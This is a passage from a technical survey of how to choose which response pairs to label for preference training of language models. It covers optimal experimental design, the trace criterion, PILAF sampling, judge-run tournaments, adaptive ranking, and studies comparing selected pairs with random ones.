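### What should a design minimize?

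With several unknown weights, the information is a matrix, and a design needs a single number to optimize. There are three standard choices:

- D-optimal designs maximize the determinant of the information matrix. This minimizes the volume of the region of weights that are consistent with the labels.
- A-optimal designs minimize the sum of the variances of the weights. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) prefers this criterion when the aim is a short confidence interval for each quantity separately.
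- G-optimal designs minimize the largest variance among a set of predictions.

Shen and colleagues favor D-optimality for reward models, partly because it doesn't require inverting the matrix or specifying which predictions matter. But for a developer who wants a good policy, some predictions matter more than others. As with coverage, errors matter most for the responses that the policy produces often.

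Other researchers choose criteria for specific goals. Scheid, Boursier and Durmus (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, also fix the batch in advance, but judge it by simple regret, the reward lost by choosing the response that looks best after labeling. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim to order every pair correctly. They object that D- and G-optimal designs are based only on the width of the confidence interval for a reward difference, not on whether the interval includes zero. Their criterion divides the uncertainty about each pair by its reward gap, so it prioritizes near-ties.

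Meeting that goal can take many labels and do little for the policy. If the rewards of two responses differ by 0.01, a 95% chance of ordering them correctly requires about 108,000 labels on the pair. But when β is 1, estimating the gap as −0.01 instead of 0.01 changes the ratio of the policy's probabilities for the two responses by only 2%.

### The trace criterion

Han and colleagues judge a design by the objective of preference training itself. They derive their criterion for DPO. The argument is simplest for a log-linear policy, in which each response's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features:

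1. For each pair, list how much the reward difference implied by the policy changes when each parameter changes. For a log-linear policy, this list is β times the difference in features.
2. Form the covariance matrix of these lists, as for shared features earlier, weighting each pair by its share of the labels. Call the result Σ. With n labels, the covariance of the errors in the parameters is roughly proportional to Σ⁻¹/n.
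3. Calculate the policy's information matrix, I. For a log-linear policy, this is the covariance of the features among responses drawn from the optimal policy. It measures how much each parameter affects the responses that the policy actually produces.
4. As shown earlier, a policy falls short of the optimum by β × KL(π, π*). If the parameters have small errors Δ, this is about (β/2) × ΔᵀIΔ, so I determines how much each error costs.
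5. Averaging over the errors gives a shortfall roughly proportional to trace(I Σ⁻¹)/n, where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The best design minimizes trace(I Σ⁻¹). If the parameters don't interact, this is a sum with one term per parameter. Each term is the parameter's importance, meaning how much the policy depends on it, divided by the information the design provides about it. If we could divide a fixed total of information freely among the parameters, each should get an amount proportional to the square root of its importance. A parameter 100 times as important as another should get ten times as much information.

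Han and colleagues prove that, given enough labels, the DPO policy's shortfall is with high probability at most a constant times the trace divided by n. They also prove that no method can achieve an average shortfall below (β/2n) times the trace over a range of possible true policies. Both bounds depend on n and the trace in the same way.

For log-linear policies, however, the upper bound on the average shortfall is at least 8d times the lower bound, where d is the number of independent parameters. With 128 features, the ratio is more than 1,000. The bounds therefore can't establish that a design with a trace 10% or even 50% lower than another's gives a better policy. A large-sample approximation can rank such designs, but it needs the factor p(1 − p), which Han and colleagues absorb into their constants.

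### An example with three responses

If every response has its own score, Σ is β² times the scaled Laplacian. With β at 1, the criterion becomes

sum over all pairs of π*(i) × π*(j) × R(i, j)

Here R is the effective resistance between two responses when each link's resistance is 1 divided by its share of the labels. A high R between two responses matters little if the optimal policy rarely produces one of them.

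Suppose the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.8 and B and C 0.1 each. If we compare A with B half the time and A with C half the time, each link has a resistance of 2, and B and C are connected through A with a resistance of 4. The criterion is 0.08 × 2 + 0.08 × 2 + 0.01 × 4 = 0.36. The other designs work out the same way:

| Share of labels on A–B, A–C, B–C | Criterion | Extra labels needed, equally good responses | Extra labels needed, A much better |
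|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.36 | 11% | 33% |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.34 | 5% | 7% |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.325 | 0% | 0% |
| 50%, 0%, 50% | 0.50 | 54% | 44% |

The 40/40/20 split is almost exactly optimal. Comparing B with C is worthwhile even though the policy rarely produces either, because those labels also provide indirect information about how A compares with each of them. If the responses are equally good, D- and A-optimal designs use all three pairs equally, and optimizing the trace criterion instead saves only about 5% of the labels. Choosing an unlikely response as the center of a star, as in the last row, wastes far more labels.

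The last two columns include the variance of the labels. If the responses are equally good, A is likely only because the reference policy already favored it. Every label then has the same variance, so the percentages follow directly from the criterion. If the reference policy gave all three responses the same probability, A must have a reward about 2.1 higher than the others. It then wins 89% of its comparisons, which makes the labels from those comparisons less informative. The best split hardly changes, but a star centered on A becomes much less efficient.

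The variance matters more when we divide labels between prompts. Suppose two prompts have two responses each, and the optimal probabilities are 50% and 50% for the first prompt and 98% and 2% for the second. By the trace criterion, the first prompt should get 78% of the labels. This split is right if all the responses are equally good. But if the reference policy gave equal probabilities and the 98% comes from a difference in reward, the labels on the second prompt are nearly unanimous, so each gives less information. With β at 1, this exactly offsets the prompt's lower importance, and the two prompts should get equal shares.

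### Using the reference policy instead of the optimum

The criterion depends on the optimal policy, which the labels are supposed to reveal. This is a common difficulty in experimental design. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) notes that D-optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model also depend on the unknown scores. One solution is to update the design as labels arrive, but that isn't possible when the batch is fixed.

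Han and colleagues instead calculate the design from the reference policy. They prove that if the optimal policy's parameters are close enough to the reference policy's, the resulting trace is within a bounded factor of the best possible trace, and that this factor approaches 1 as the distance between the parameters shrinks. The theorem doesn't show whether real models are close enough.

Using the reference policy in place of the optimal policy can give a worse result than using all pairs equally. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so we use the 40/40/20 split, but the optimal policy gives B 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. The criterion is then 0.369, worse than the 0.34 from using all pairs equally. With β at 1, such a reversal requires B's reward to be 4.2 higher than A's. With β at 0.1, a difference of 0.42 is enough, along with a smaller advantage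 for C over A. The reference policy is therefore least reliable as a substitute when β is small and training is expected to change the policy a lot.

### Where the assumptions fail

The theory assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that some setting of the parameters produces the optimal policy exactly. Earlier sections gave reasons to doubt the first assumption, and the second is at best approximately true. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions may hold only approximately for large language models. Three other conditions are particularly hard to meet.

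One requirement is that the DPO loss has a single best setting of the parameters. Neural networks don't meet it because many settings produce the same policy. For example, swapping two internal units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the policy.

The proof also requires the responses to every prompt to differ in every direction that the comparisons as a whole can identify, so that the policy's information matrix has no zero eigenvalues in those directions. Eight responses can differ in at most seven independent directions, while an embedding may have thousands of features. Enough variety across all the prompts together would probably be sufficient.

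The hardest condition to work around is the number of labels, n. The upper bound applies only once n exceeds a threshold that grows with the number of parameters, and language models have hundreds of millions or billions of parameters. In one of the experiments below, Han and colleagues train every parameter of GPT-2-large on 175 pairs. With so few labels for so many parameters, the theory can suggest which pairs to choose but doesn't guarantee the result, so support for the method has to come from experiments.

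### Tests on synthetic data

Han and colleagues first ran simulations that satisfied most of the theory's assumptions. In the simplest simulation, every response had its own score, the reference policy strongly favored some responses, and the true rewards were close together. They compared four designs: the best design for the true optimum, the design calculated from the reference policy, equal use of all pairs, and pairs drawn according to the reference policy's probabilities.

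The first two gave almost identical results and clearly beat the others. The test favored using the reference policy as a substitute, since small differences in reward keep the optimal policy close to the reference. Drawing pairs by probability did worst and barely improved with more labels. The square-root rule helps explain why. When every other response is compared with one dominant response, a response 100 times less likely than another should get about a tenth as many labels, but sampling by probability gives it about a hundredth as many.

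Han and colleagues found similar results in a second simulation with shared features, which had 200 training prompts, 16 responses per prompt and 12 features. They compared their design with two published methods. Their design's shortfall was 4% to 44% smaller, depending on the number of labels, than that of Dope, which uses D-optimal design to learn rankings. It was 58% to 61% smaller than that of ActiveDPO. The comparison with Dope is more informative, because ActiveDPO normally updates its choices as labels arrive and here had to choose all its pairs in one batch.

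### Tests on language models

Three further tests used real language models:

| Test | Candidates | Pairs used for training | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, choosing prompts | 1,000 prompts with one pair each | 175 | The first 175 pairs |
| IMDb, choosing responses | 175 prompts with 8 responses each | 175, one per prompt | The first two responses to each prompt |
| Anthropic-HH | 160,800 existing pairs | 80,400 or 96,480 | The first pairs in the dataset |

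In the IMDb tests, GPT-2-large wrote film reviews, and the reward was a classifier's score for how positive each review was. Han and colleagues represented each response by the network's internal features at the response's last word and calculated the design from those features. They trained policies with seven values of β and repeated the procedure 30 times for the first test and 80 times for the second. In both tests, the selected pairs gave a better trade-off between reward and departure from the reference policy.

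These baselines are weak. The eight responses are independent samples from the same model, so comparing the first two amounts to choosing a pair at random. The tests show that the design can beat random choice when labels are very scarce, but not that it beats simpler rules. The trace falls as feature differences get larger, so picking the two responses whose features differ most might achieve much of the gain. Han and colleagues didn't test such a rule, or a D-optimal design, on a language model.

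For the Anthropic-HH test, Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, was trained on the human-labeled HH-RLHF data. GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' answers with the dataset's preferred answers on 500 prompts. Training on the selected pairs gave higher win rates than the baseline for both training set sizes and at all three levels of sampling randomness.

We can learn little from this result about which responses to compare, because each candidate was an existing pair, usually the only one for its prompt, so the method chose which conversations to train on. It also kept half or more of the pool, so even an unrelated selection would share about half its pairs with the baseline. The baseline took the first pairs in the dataset, which is as good as random selection only if the dataset is in random order, and Han and colleagues don't mention shuffling it. If the file groups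 the helpfulness and harmlessness data separately, the baseline would have an unbalanced mixture, and a random sample might also have beaten it.

### Changing how the responses are sampled

Feng and colleagues' method, PILAF, leaves the choice of pairs to chance but changes how the model generates the responses. It applies once training has begun, when the current policy π already differs from the reference policy π₀. Half the time, PILAF draws both responses from the current policy. The other half, it draws one from each of two modified policies:

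π⁺ ∝ π × (π/π₀)^β and π⁻ ∝ π × (π₀/π)^β

The first policy goes further in the direction training has taken, and the second moves part of the way back toward the reference policy. The model can sample from both by adjusting its scores for each next word.

This mixture corrects how DPO weights pairs. The ideal update is proportional to the true reward gap minus the gap implied by the current policy. DPO's average update instead depends on the difference between the chances of winning that these gaps imply. When the two gaps are similar, this is about p(1 − p) times the ideal update, so DPO's update is too small for pairs where the policy implies a near-certain winner. In its exact form, PILAF's mixture draws each pair in proportion to π(i) × π(j) / (p(1 − p)), which cancels this factor. Feng and colleagues prove that the DPO update then points in the direction that improves the true objective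 fastest, apart from a second-order error.

With this sampling, the labels provide information about each parameter in proportion to its importance to the policy. Minimizing the trace criterion gives a less extreme allocation, closer to the square root of importance. In the example with three equally good responses, proportional sampling puts 47% of the labels on each of A's pairs and 6% on B against C, if we exclude pairs of identical responses. The criterion is then 0.34, the same as with equal sampling of all pairs. Pointing each update in the best direction therefore doesn't minimize the final error for a given number of labels. But PILAF is easier to apply, since it requires no feature matrix and no optimization over pairs.

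Feng and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with HH-RLHF prompts and a Skywork reward model as the simulated annotator. In the first round, the current and reference policies are identical, so PILAF is the same as ordinary sampling. They therefore compared methods in the second round, starting from the same model:

| Sampling method | Reward | KL divergence | Objective (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
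| Both responses from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
| Best and worst of 8, by the policy's implied reward | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 |
| One from the current policy, one from the reference policy | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 |

PILAF had the highest reward and the best objective value, and it matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. About three quarters of its advantage over ordinary sampling comes from staying closer to the reference policy rather than higher reward. When the policy generated new responses at every training step, PILAF again did best, with an objective of −6.42, compared with −6.77 for pairing the best and worst of eight responses and −7.11 for ordinary sampling. PILAF needs about 50% more computation to generate each pair but no extra labels.

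PILAF changes nothing in the first round, but developers can still use the trace criterion to choose among the responses. In later rounds, they could in principle combine the two by generating a pool of responses with PILAF and selecting pairs from it with the trace criterion, but neither paper tests this.

### Choosing pairs when scores are known

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also start from the direction of the update, but they assume that every response has a score. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, they want a model to write in the style of a particular user. For each prompt, they generate ten responses and score them by ROUGE, which measures how many words a text shares with what the user wrote. They then look for the pair that would raise the expected score most in one small DPO step.

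The exact answer depends on the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, which are the directions in parameter space that make each response more likely. Calculating these for every response would be too expensive. Jin and colleagues assume that the gradients are nearly perpendicular and about equally long. The expected improvement is then proportional to

(winner's score − loser's score) × σ(−z)

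Here z is the reward gap that the policy already assigns to the pair, and σ is the logistic function. The second factor is close to 1 when the policy is confident in the wrong ranking and close to 0 when it is confident in the right one. Before training, z is 0 for every pair, so the rule picks the best and worst responses.

If the gradients are equally long but not perpendicular, the improvement is also multiplied by 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. With a cosine of 0.9, a pair would need ten times the score difference to be as useful as a perpendicular one. Jin and colleagues prove that a limited correlation doesn't reverse the direction of improvement, but it can still change which pair is best. Another reason to consider this factor is that Razin and colleagues found that similar internal representations predict a loss of probability for preferred responses.

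Jin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on four writing tasks, using the 50 users with the most data. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores, which count shared single words:

| Task | Best other method | Score difference only | With the factor σ(−z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.417 | 0.448 | 0.448 |
| Product reviews | 0.464 | 0.496 | 0.499 |
| News headlines | 0.227 | 0.251 | 0.264 |
| Book reviews | 0.341 | 0.383 | 0.386 |

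Except for headlines, nearly all the gain came from the score difference, so the extra factor from the gradient analysis added little. The comparison also favored the new method, which chose training pairs using the same kind of score that the researchers used for testing. The competing methods relied on the policy's own probabilities or on random samples.

The rule can't reduce the number of human labels the way an experimental design can, because it needs scores for all ten responses before it can select a pair. It is useful when responses are easy to score, as with an automatic metric or a trusted reward model, and the remaining decision is which pairs to train on.

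## When does it pay to choose pairs one after another?

Adaptive methods choose each pair, or each round of pairs, after seeing the results so far. Sports tournaments and sorting algorithms are familiar examples. A developer who fixes all the pairs in advance, as in the previous section, can't use the first labels to decide which pairs to label next.

### Tournaments among eight responses

Suppose a prompt has eight responses and, for now, that the better response in each pair always wins. A round robin compares every pair. A knockout pairs the responses at random, drops the losers, and repeats until one is left. Swiss pairing keeps every response and, in each round, matches responses with the same number of wins, without repeating a pair.

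Sorting algorithms are designed to rank all the responses. Quicksort picks one response at random, compares every other response with it to split them into a better and a worse group, then does the same within each group. Mergesort sorts each half of the responses separately, then combines the halves by repeatedly comparing the best remaining response in each.

| Form | Comparisons | Rounds | What it determines |
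|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 28 | 1 | Full order |
| Knockout | 7 | 3 | The best |
| Swiss pairing | 12 | 3 | The best, the worst, and a rough grouping of the others |
| Quicksort | About 17 on average | About 4 on average | Full order |
| Mergesort | About 16 on average | Up to 11 | Full order |

A knockout takes N − 1 comparisons, as in the earlier best-of-16 example. The log₂ N that Pukdee and colleagues count is only the number of rounds.

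We learn little about the other seven responses from the knockout. The second-best response can only have lost to the winner, but it reaches the final only if the two started in opposite halves of the draw, which has probability 4/7. To find it for certain, we can compare the three responses that lost to the winner, which takes two more comparisons.

### When labels can be wrong

In a knockout tournament among eight responses, a single wrong label can eliminate the best one. If the best response has an 80% chance of winning each comparison, it survives all three rounds only 51% of the time. Deciding each match by a majority of three labels raises this to 72% and takes 21 labels. Using five labels per match raises it to 84% but takes 35 labels, more than the 28 needed for a round robin with one label per pair.

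In a round robin of eight responses, one wrong label takes away only one of the best response's seven wins. In three Swiss rounds, it leaves the best response with two wins while another response may be unbeaten, so correcting the mistake takes more rounds. *DR-Arena* (2026), which ranks six research agents, runs more than the minimum of three Swiss rounds to reduce early noise.

If the labels will also train a reward model, it matters which pairs are compared, as well as which response wins. Half the responses in a knockout appear in only one comparison. With one label per match, the winner never loses, so the data would fail Ford's condition for fitting a separate score to each response. More labels per match would help, but the graph would still be sparse. If the responses are equally good and the matches are treated as fixed, 40 labels on each of the seven matches give an expected sum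 of squared errors in the scores of 0.85. The same 280 labels gave 0.61 for a star, 1.05 for a chain and 0.35 for the complete graph.

### Tournaments with model judges

Adaptive tournaments are easiest to run when a language model is the judge, because it can answer within seconds. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) uses a knockout to choose which of eight candidate answers a model should return. Each match is decided by a vote across five judge prompts, each about a different aspect, such as logical soundness. Each prompt is run twice with the answers in opposite orders, because judges tend to favor an answer for its position. A tournament has seven matches, so it takes 7 × 5 × 2 = 70 judgments.

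Asking the judge about different aspects worked much better than repeating one general question. With candidates from GPT-5.2, tournaments with one general judgment per match selected a correct answer to 28% of competition mathematics problems. Using the majority of five general judgments raised this to 31%, and using votes on five aspects raised it to 40%. The calculation above assumed independent errors, but one judge often repeats the same mistake across votes.

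Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, use tournaments during reinforcement learning. The model writes eight attempts at a task such as planning a trip, and a judge model compares them. Their ranking sets the rewards, which run in equal steps from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst. The table shows how often two other judges preferred the trained model's travel plans to reference plans:

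| Form | Comparisons per group of eight | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 16.4% |
| Each attempt against one reference attempt | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss pairing | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

The second row is a star centered on the attempt the model writes when it always picks the most likely next word. The seeded knockout first runs this star to get a rough ranking, then draws the bracket so that the strongest attempts meet late. In double elimination, an attempt drops out after two losses, and the draw is random.

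The seeded knockout nearly matched the round robin while using half as many comparisons. Zhang and colleagues credit the seeding, because random draws can eliminate good attempts early. However, they didn't include a randomly drawn knockout in their comparison, so it doesn't separate the effect of seeding from the effect of the format. Guan and Du found that redrawing the bracket at random made little difference, because most problems had several correct candidates. A bad draw can do more harm in Zhang and colleagues' method, because its rewards depend on every position in the ranking, whereas Guan and Du needed only one good winner.

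Evaluators also use Swiss pairing to rank whole models. *PsychePass* (2026), which compares models as therapists, found that four Swiss rounds gave nearly the same ranking as a round robin at about half the cost. *HumorRank* (2026) ranks nine models by how funny their jokes are. With a round robin, two judge models disagreed on average about the order of 2 of the 36 pairs of models. The average was about 2.5 pairs with three Swiss rounds, which use 12 pairs per prompt, and about 3.5 with two rounds. These rankings combine results from many prompts, so much of the noise averages out, an advantage that is missing when ranking eight responses to one prompt.

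### How much can adaptive ranking save?

Sorting n items takes at least about n log₂ n comparisons if any order is possible. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) shows that far fewer are enough when each item has a known position in d-dimensional space and a person prefers items closer to an unknown ideal point.

In the one-dimensional case, responses might differ only in length, and each reader prefers those closer to an ideal length. Preferring a 300-word response to a 500-word one means that the reader's ideal is below 400 words, the midpoint. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and if all the midpoints are different, they divide the line into 29 segments. Each segment corresponds to one order of preference, so only 29 of the 40,320 conceivable orders are possible. Five comparisons are enough to find the right segment if each one halves the remaining segments.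 Choosing pairs at random works badly because identifying the order requires comparing the two pairs whose midpoints are on either side of the reader's ideal, and a random selection probably misses at least one of them unless it includes nearly every pair.

In more dimensions, Jamieson and Nowak's method takes the items in random order and requests a label only when earlier labels don't already imply the answer. This needs about d log n labels on average. But the saving disappears when the number of items is no more than d + 1, because every order is then possible:

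| Dimensions | Possible orders of eight responses | Minimum comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 5 |
| 2 | 351 | 9 |
| 7 or more | 40,320 | 16 |

An embedding has thousands of dimensions, so the theory doesn't guarantee that choosing pairs one after another will reduce the number of labels needed for eight responses to a single prompt, unless preferences depend on only a few of those dimensions. Choosing pairs this way could still help if the same weights apply to many prompts, because labels on one prompt might then determine which response is preferred in pairs from another.

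Wrong labels increase the number of comparisons needed. If errors are independent, a majority vote on each question fixes them, and the number of votes needed grows as 1/(1 − 2p)², where p is the chance of an error. Repeating a question doesn't help if a person makes the same mistake every time, so Jamieson and Nowak's robust method asks about other items that probably lie between the two in question. They tested it on people's judgments of how similar 100 sounds were. With two dimensions, it used 14.5% of the pairs, and its rankings disagreed with 31% of the judgments, compared with 23% for rankings from a two-dimensional map fitted to all the data.

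### Ranking without a formula

*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) ranks items by Borda count, the average chance of beating the others, and sorts them into groups of chosen sizes, such as the top two and the rest. It doesn't assume that items have positions or that comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model. The algorithm repeatedly compares each undecided item with a random opponent. It stops choosing an item for new comparisons once the item's confidence interval shows which group it belongs to.

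Leaving out constants and logarithms, an item needs 1/gap² labels, where the gap is the distance from its score to the nearest group boundary, measured to the closest item on the other side. A method that chooses pairs at random in advance has to give every item as many labels as the hardest one. The saving therefore depends on both the scores and the goal. For eight responses, with Δ as the smallest gap that matters:

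| Scores | Goal | Fixed in advance | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | The best | 8/Δ² | 2.5/Δ² |
| Evenly spaced | Full order | 8/Δ² | 8/Δ² |
| Four equally good, four equally poor | The top four | 8/Δ² | 8/Δ² |

In the top row, the worst responses are far from the boundary and drop out early. In the other rows, every response is equally hard to place, so choosing pairs one after another can't save any labels. For larger pools, the saving can be much greater, up to a factor of about n.

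Heckel and colleagues also prove that knowing the Bradley-Terry formula reduces the number of labels by at most a logarithmic factor, provided that no win is close to certain. This is compatible with the earlier finding that a sparse graph such as a star is useless without the formula, because their algorithm compares each item with opponents drawn from the whole pool. It therefore measures the Borda count directly and has no missing pairs to fill in. If wins are nearly certain, the formula helps a great deal, because the problem becomes sorting. In simulations with ten items, two algorithms designed for more structured preferences needed fewer labels when wins were nearly certain, but failed much more often when some of the win probabilities were replaced by random numbers.

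These guarantees require far more labels than most preference datasets have. Even with the narrower confidence intervals from those simulations and a 10% risk of failure, the algorithm needs about 27 comparisons per response to separate two of eight responses whose Borda counts differ by 0.5. With one label per pair, it would never drop a response.

### Sorting again and again

Maystre and Grossglauser (2015) study smaller budgets in *Just Sort It!*. They run a sorting algorithm on noisy labels repeatedly until the budget runs out. They then discard the sorted lists and fit Bradley-Terry scores to all the labels.

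Maystre and Grossglauser prove that noisy labels do limited damage to a ranking made with Quicksort, even though sorting infers most of the order from indirect evidence and one wrong label early on can put a response in the wrong group for good. The total distance of all responses from their true positions is at most twice the sum of the distances between the responses in each wrongly ordered pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these errors are mostly between responses that are close together. If rewards are spaced about evenly on average, one run gives a total error proportional to n, the number of responses, and no method that compares each pair at most once can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

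In a test with 100 kinds of sushi, repeated sorting produced better rankings than comparing random pairs and matched two Bayesian methods that took hours to choose 10,000 pairs. With 6,120 animated images and simulated labels, Mergesort needed about half as many comparisons as random selection to reach the same accuracy.

Uncertainty sampling, which always compares the two items with the closest estimated scores, did well on simulated data but got worse on the sushi data as labels accumulated. It used more and more of the labels on a few pairs that were hard to tell apart. Quicksort also tends to compare items close together in the ranking in its later stages, but it can't get stuck on one pair because each run compares any pair at most once.

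The advantage of sorting is smaller for a single prompt. Sorting eight responses once uses about 16 of the 28 possible pairs, while sorting 6,120 items once uses less than 1% of the possible pairs.

### Close matches and uncertain ones

Swiss pairing and several adaptive schemes for educational assessment also match items of similar strength. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) explains that such comparisons yield more information. When each item has a separate score, this follows from the factor p(1 − p) in the previous section. That factor does not account for how much is already known about the pair.

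In *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design*, Glickman and Jensen (2005) take this into account with a Bayesian method. They start with a probability distribution over the scores and choose the pairing expected to change it most, measured by KL divergence. After seeing the results, they can update the distribution and choose again.

The expected gain from one label is roughly ½ log(1 + v × p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability that the first response wins and v is the variance of the current estimate of the score difference. Suppose A and B are evenly matched and well studied, with a v of 0.2. C is expected to beat D 80% of the time, but with a v of 2. The gain is about 0.02 for A against B and 0.14 for C against D. Uncertainty sampling would choose A and B, whereas the Bayesian rule chooses C and D because a surprising result there would change the scores much more.

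### Why a bandit collects different data

In a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs and tries to earn as much as possible while learning which is best. In a dueling bandit problem, each trial reveals only which of two options won. Some versions aim just to find the best option with few comparisons. Others also charge for showing poor options along the way, and a common measure of that cost, called regret, is

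½ × [(chance that the best option beats i − 50%) + (chance that it beats j − 50%)]

for each comparison of i with j. Suppose A is the best of three responses and beats B 60% of the time and C 90% of the time. Comparing A with B then costs 5 points, A with C 20 points, and B with C 25 points. Comparing A with itself costs nothing, so a bandit algorithm should end up showing A twice, even though the label on such a pair is worthless.

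This aim makes sense when the people who judge the responses are also users who want a good answer, but paid annotators lose nothing by reading a bad one. A developer collecting training data may also need to compare B with C. In the earlier three-response example, the best design used a fifth of its labels on that pair, though the policy would rarely produce either response. Concentrating on the best response leaves almost no comparisons between poor responses, as best-of-N data does when N is large. Even the versions that don't count regret stop once they have found the best option, however uncertain the order of the rest is.

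### Getting more from each answer

Other methods are designed to get more training data from each comparison. In *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023) have people compare clips of robots performing tasks. Each new clip is compared with either the previous clip or the best so far. If a new clip beats the best so far, the method infers that it would also beat every earlier clip, and adds those pairs to the training data.

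When the defender is the best clip so far, each label gives nearly two pairs on average in a long sequence, compared with about 1.4 when the defender is the previous clip. With eight clips, keeping the best as defender gives 10.6 pairs on average from seven labels. By the same reasoning, a knockout does slightly better, since its seven labels always imply 12 pairs and take three rounds instead of seven. A defender's advantage is that the person has only one new clip to watch each time.

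For the same number of labels, comparing each new clip with the best one so far raised average reward by 29% on movement tasks and success rate by 25% on object-handling tasks, relative to ordinary pairs. Inferring extra pairs assumes that preferences are transitive and labels are correct, so one wrong label can produce several wrong pairs. Like pairs taken from a ranking, the inferred pairs aren't independent evidence. The experiments used robot control, so they don't show how well the method would work for text.

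*Comparing Comparisons*, a 2024 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, instead proposes showing a person two pairs, asking which is easier to compare, and having them label only that pair. Their choice suggests which pair has the larger reward gap, which ordinary labels reveal only when people label the same pairs repeatedly. It also spares people the hardest judgments. But when responses are long, having to read four to label one pair could cancel out the benefit. The close pairs that Swiss pairing is meant to find would also tend to go unlabeled, although the person's choice suggests that their gaps are smaller.

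### The cost of waiting

Choosing pairs one after another can take longer even when it requires fewer labels. If annotators return each batch the next day, comparing eight responses takes one day with a round robin, three with a knockout and seven when challengers face a defender one at a time. Mergesort can take 11. Adding prompts doesn't add rounds, because all prompts can go through the same round together, but it can make the daily workload uneven. With 10,000 prompts, a knockout requires 40,000 comparisons on the first day, 20,000 on the second and 10,000 on the third, while Swiss pairing requires 40,000 every day.

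One way to avoid the delay is to give each prompt to a single annotator and let the software choose the next pair immediately. The annotator may also remember responses from earlier matches and so have less to read. But the result then depends on one person's taste, and asking the same person again doesn't correct a mistake they make consistently.

Waiting is a bigger problem during on-policy training. If training continues while people label a batch, the responses in later rounds no longer come from the current policy. If training pauses, expensive hardware may sit idle. Model judges make these delays much shorter but don't remove them. Guan and Du note that their knockout is slower than scoring every candidate separately, because those scores can all be computed at once.

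When people supply the labels, a few large rounds are a reasonable compromise. The first round can spread labels evenly, and later rounds can leave out pairs whose order is already clear. Glickman and Jensen's method suits this because it can choose a whole round of pairs at once.

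## Does selection beat random pairs in real training?

Two studies from 2026 give nearly opposite answers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* found that policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 selected pairs did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent improvement from selection, and selection made each cycle of choosing pairs and training on them take about 20 times as long. Both studies trained policies with DPO and used other models to label the pairs. They differ in where the responses came from, how they predicted which pairs would be useful, and how they measured success.

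### Learning from two weak answers

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed the idea behind the selection rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They argue that preference training depends mainly on how much better the winner is than the loser, so it can improve a model even when both responses are worse than what the model already writes. Imitation pulls the model toward the winner, while DPO pushes it in the direction from the loser to the winner and can move it past both.

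In a small experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81, with nearly every word a heading. When the labels were reversed, so that two headings were preferred to three, the average fell to 1.1. It hardly changed when both responses had the same number of headings.

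Geng and colleagues then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters that had previously learned only by imitating example responses. For each prompt, they paired a response from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with one from the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and labeled the larger model's response the winner, without using a judge. The average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the official Tülu 3 preference data instead raised it to 63.0, but that data required responses from much larger models and about $10,000 of labeling by GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which wrote the preferred responses, averaged only 57.5.

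They repeated this with all 21 pairs of models from the Qwen2.5 family, using GPT-4o's scores from 1 to 5 to measure the average quality gap between responses. Performance rose up to a gap of about 0.55, then leveled off. Two datasets, which paired the largest model with the second- and third-largest, made the policy worse than it was before training. In both datasets, the winning and losing responses were much better than the policy's own, and DPO lowered the probability of both. The datasets also differ in style and overall quality, so they don't isolate the effect of the gap.

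Developers have since used delta learning to train the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, according to *ActiveUltraFeedback*. The method avoids the cost of labeling pairs, but it works only where the larger model in a family is reliably better than the smaller one.

### Choosing from 30 models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* looks for large gaps without fixing the two models in advance. For each prompt, 30 open models from 12 families write a response. A predictor then estimates each response's reward, with lower and upper bounds. The predictor is 20 small networks on top of an existing reward model, and the bounds are further apart when the networks' estimates differ more. A selection rule picks two responses, a large Qwen model labels the pair, and the predictor trains on the new labels after every 64 prompts.

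The researchers propose two selection rules. Suppose the predictor gives these values for four responses:

| Response | Lower bound | Estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| B | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| C | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |

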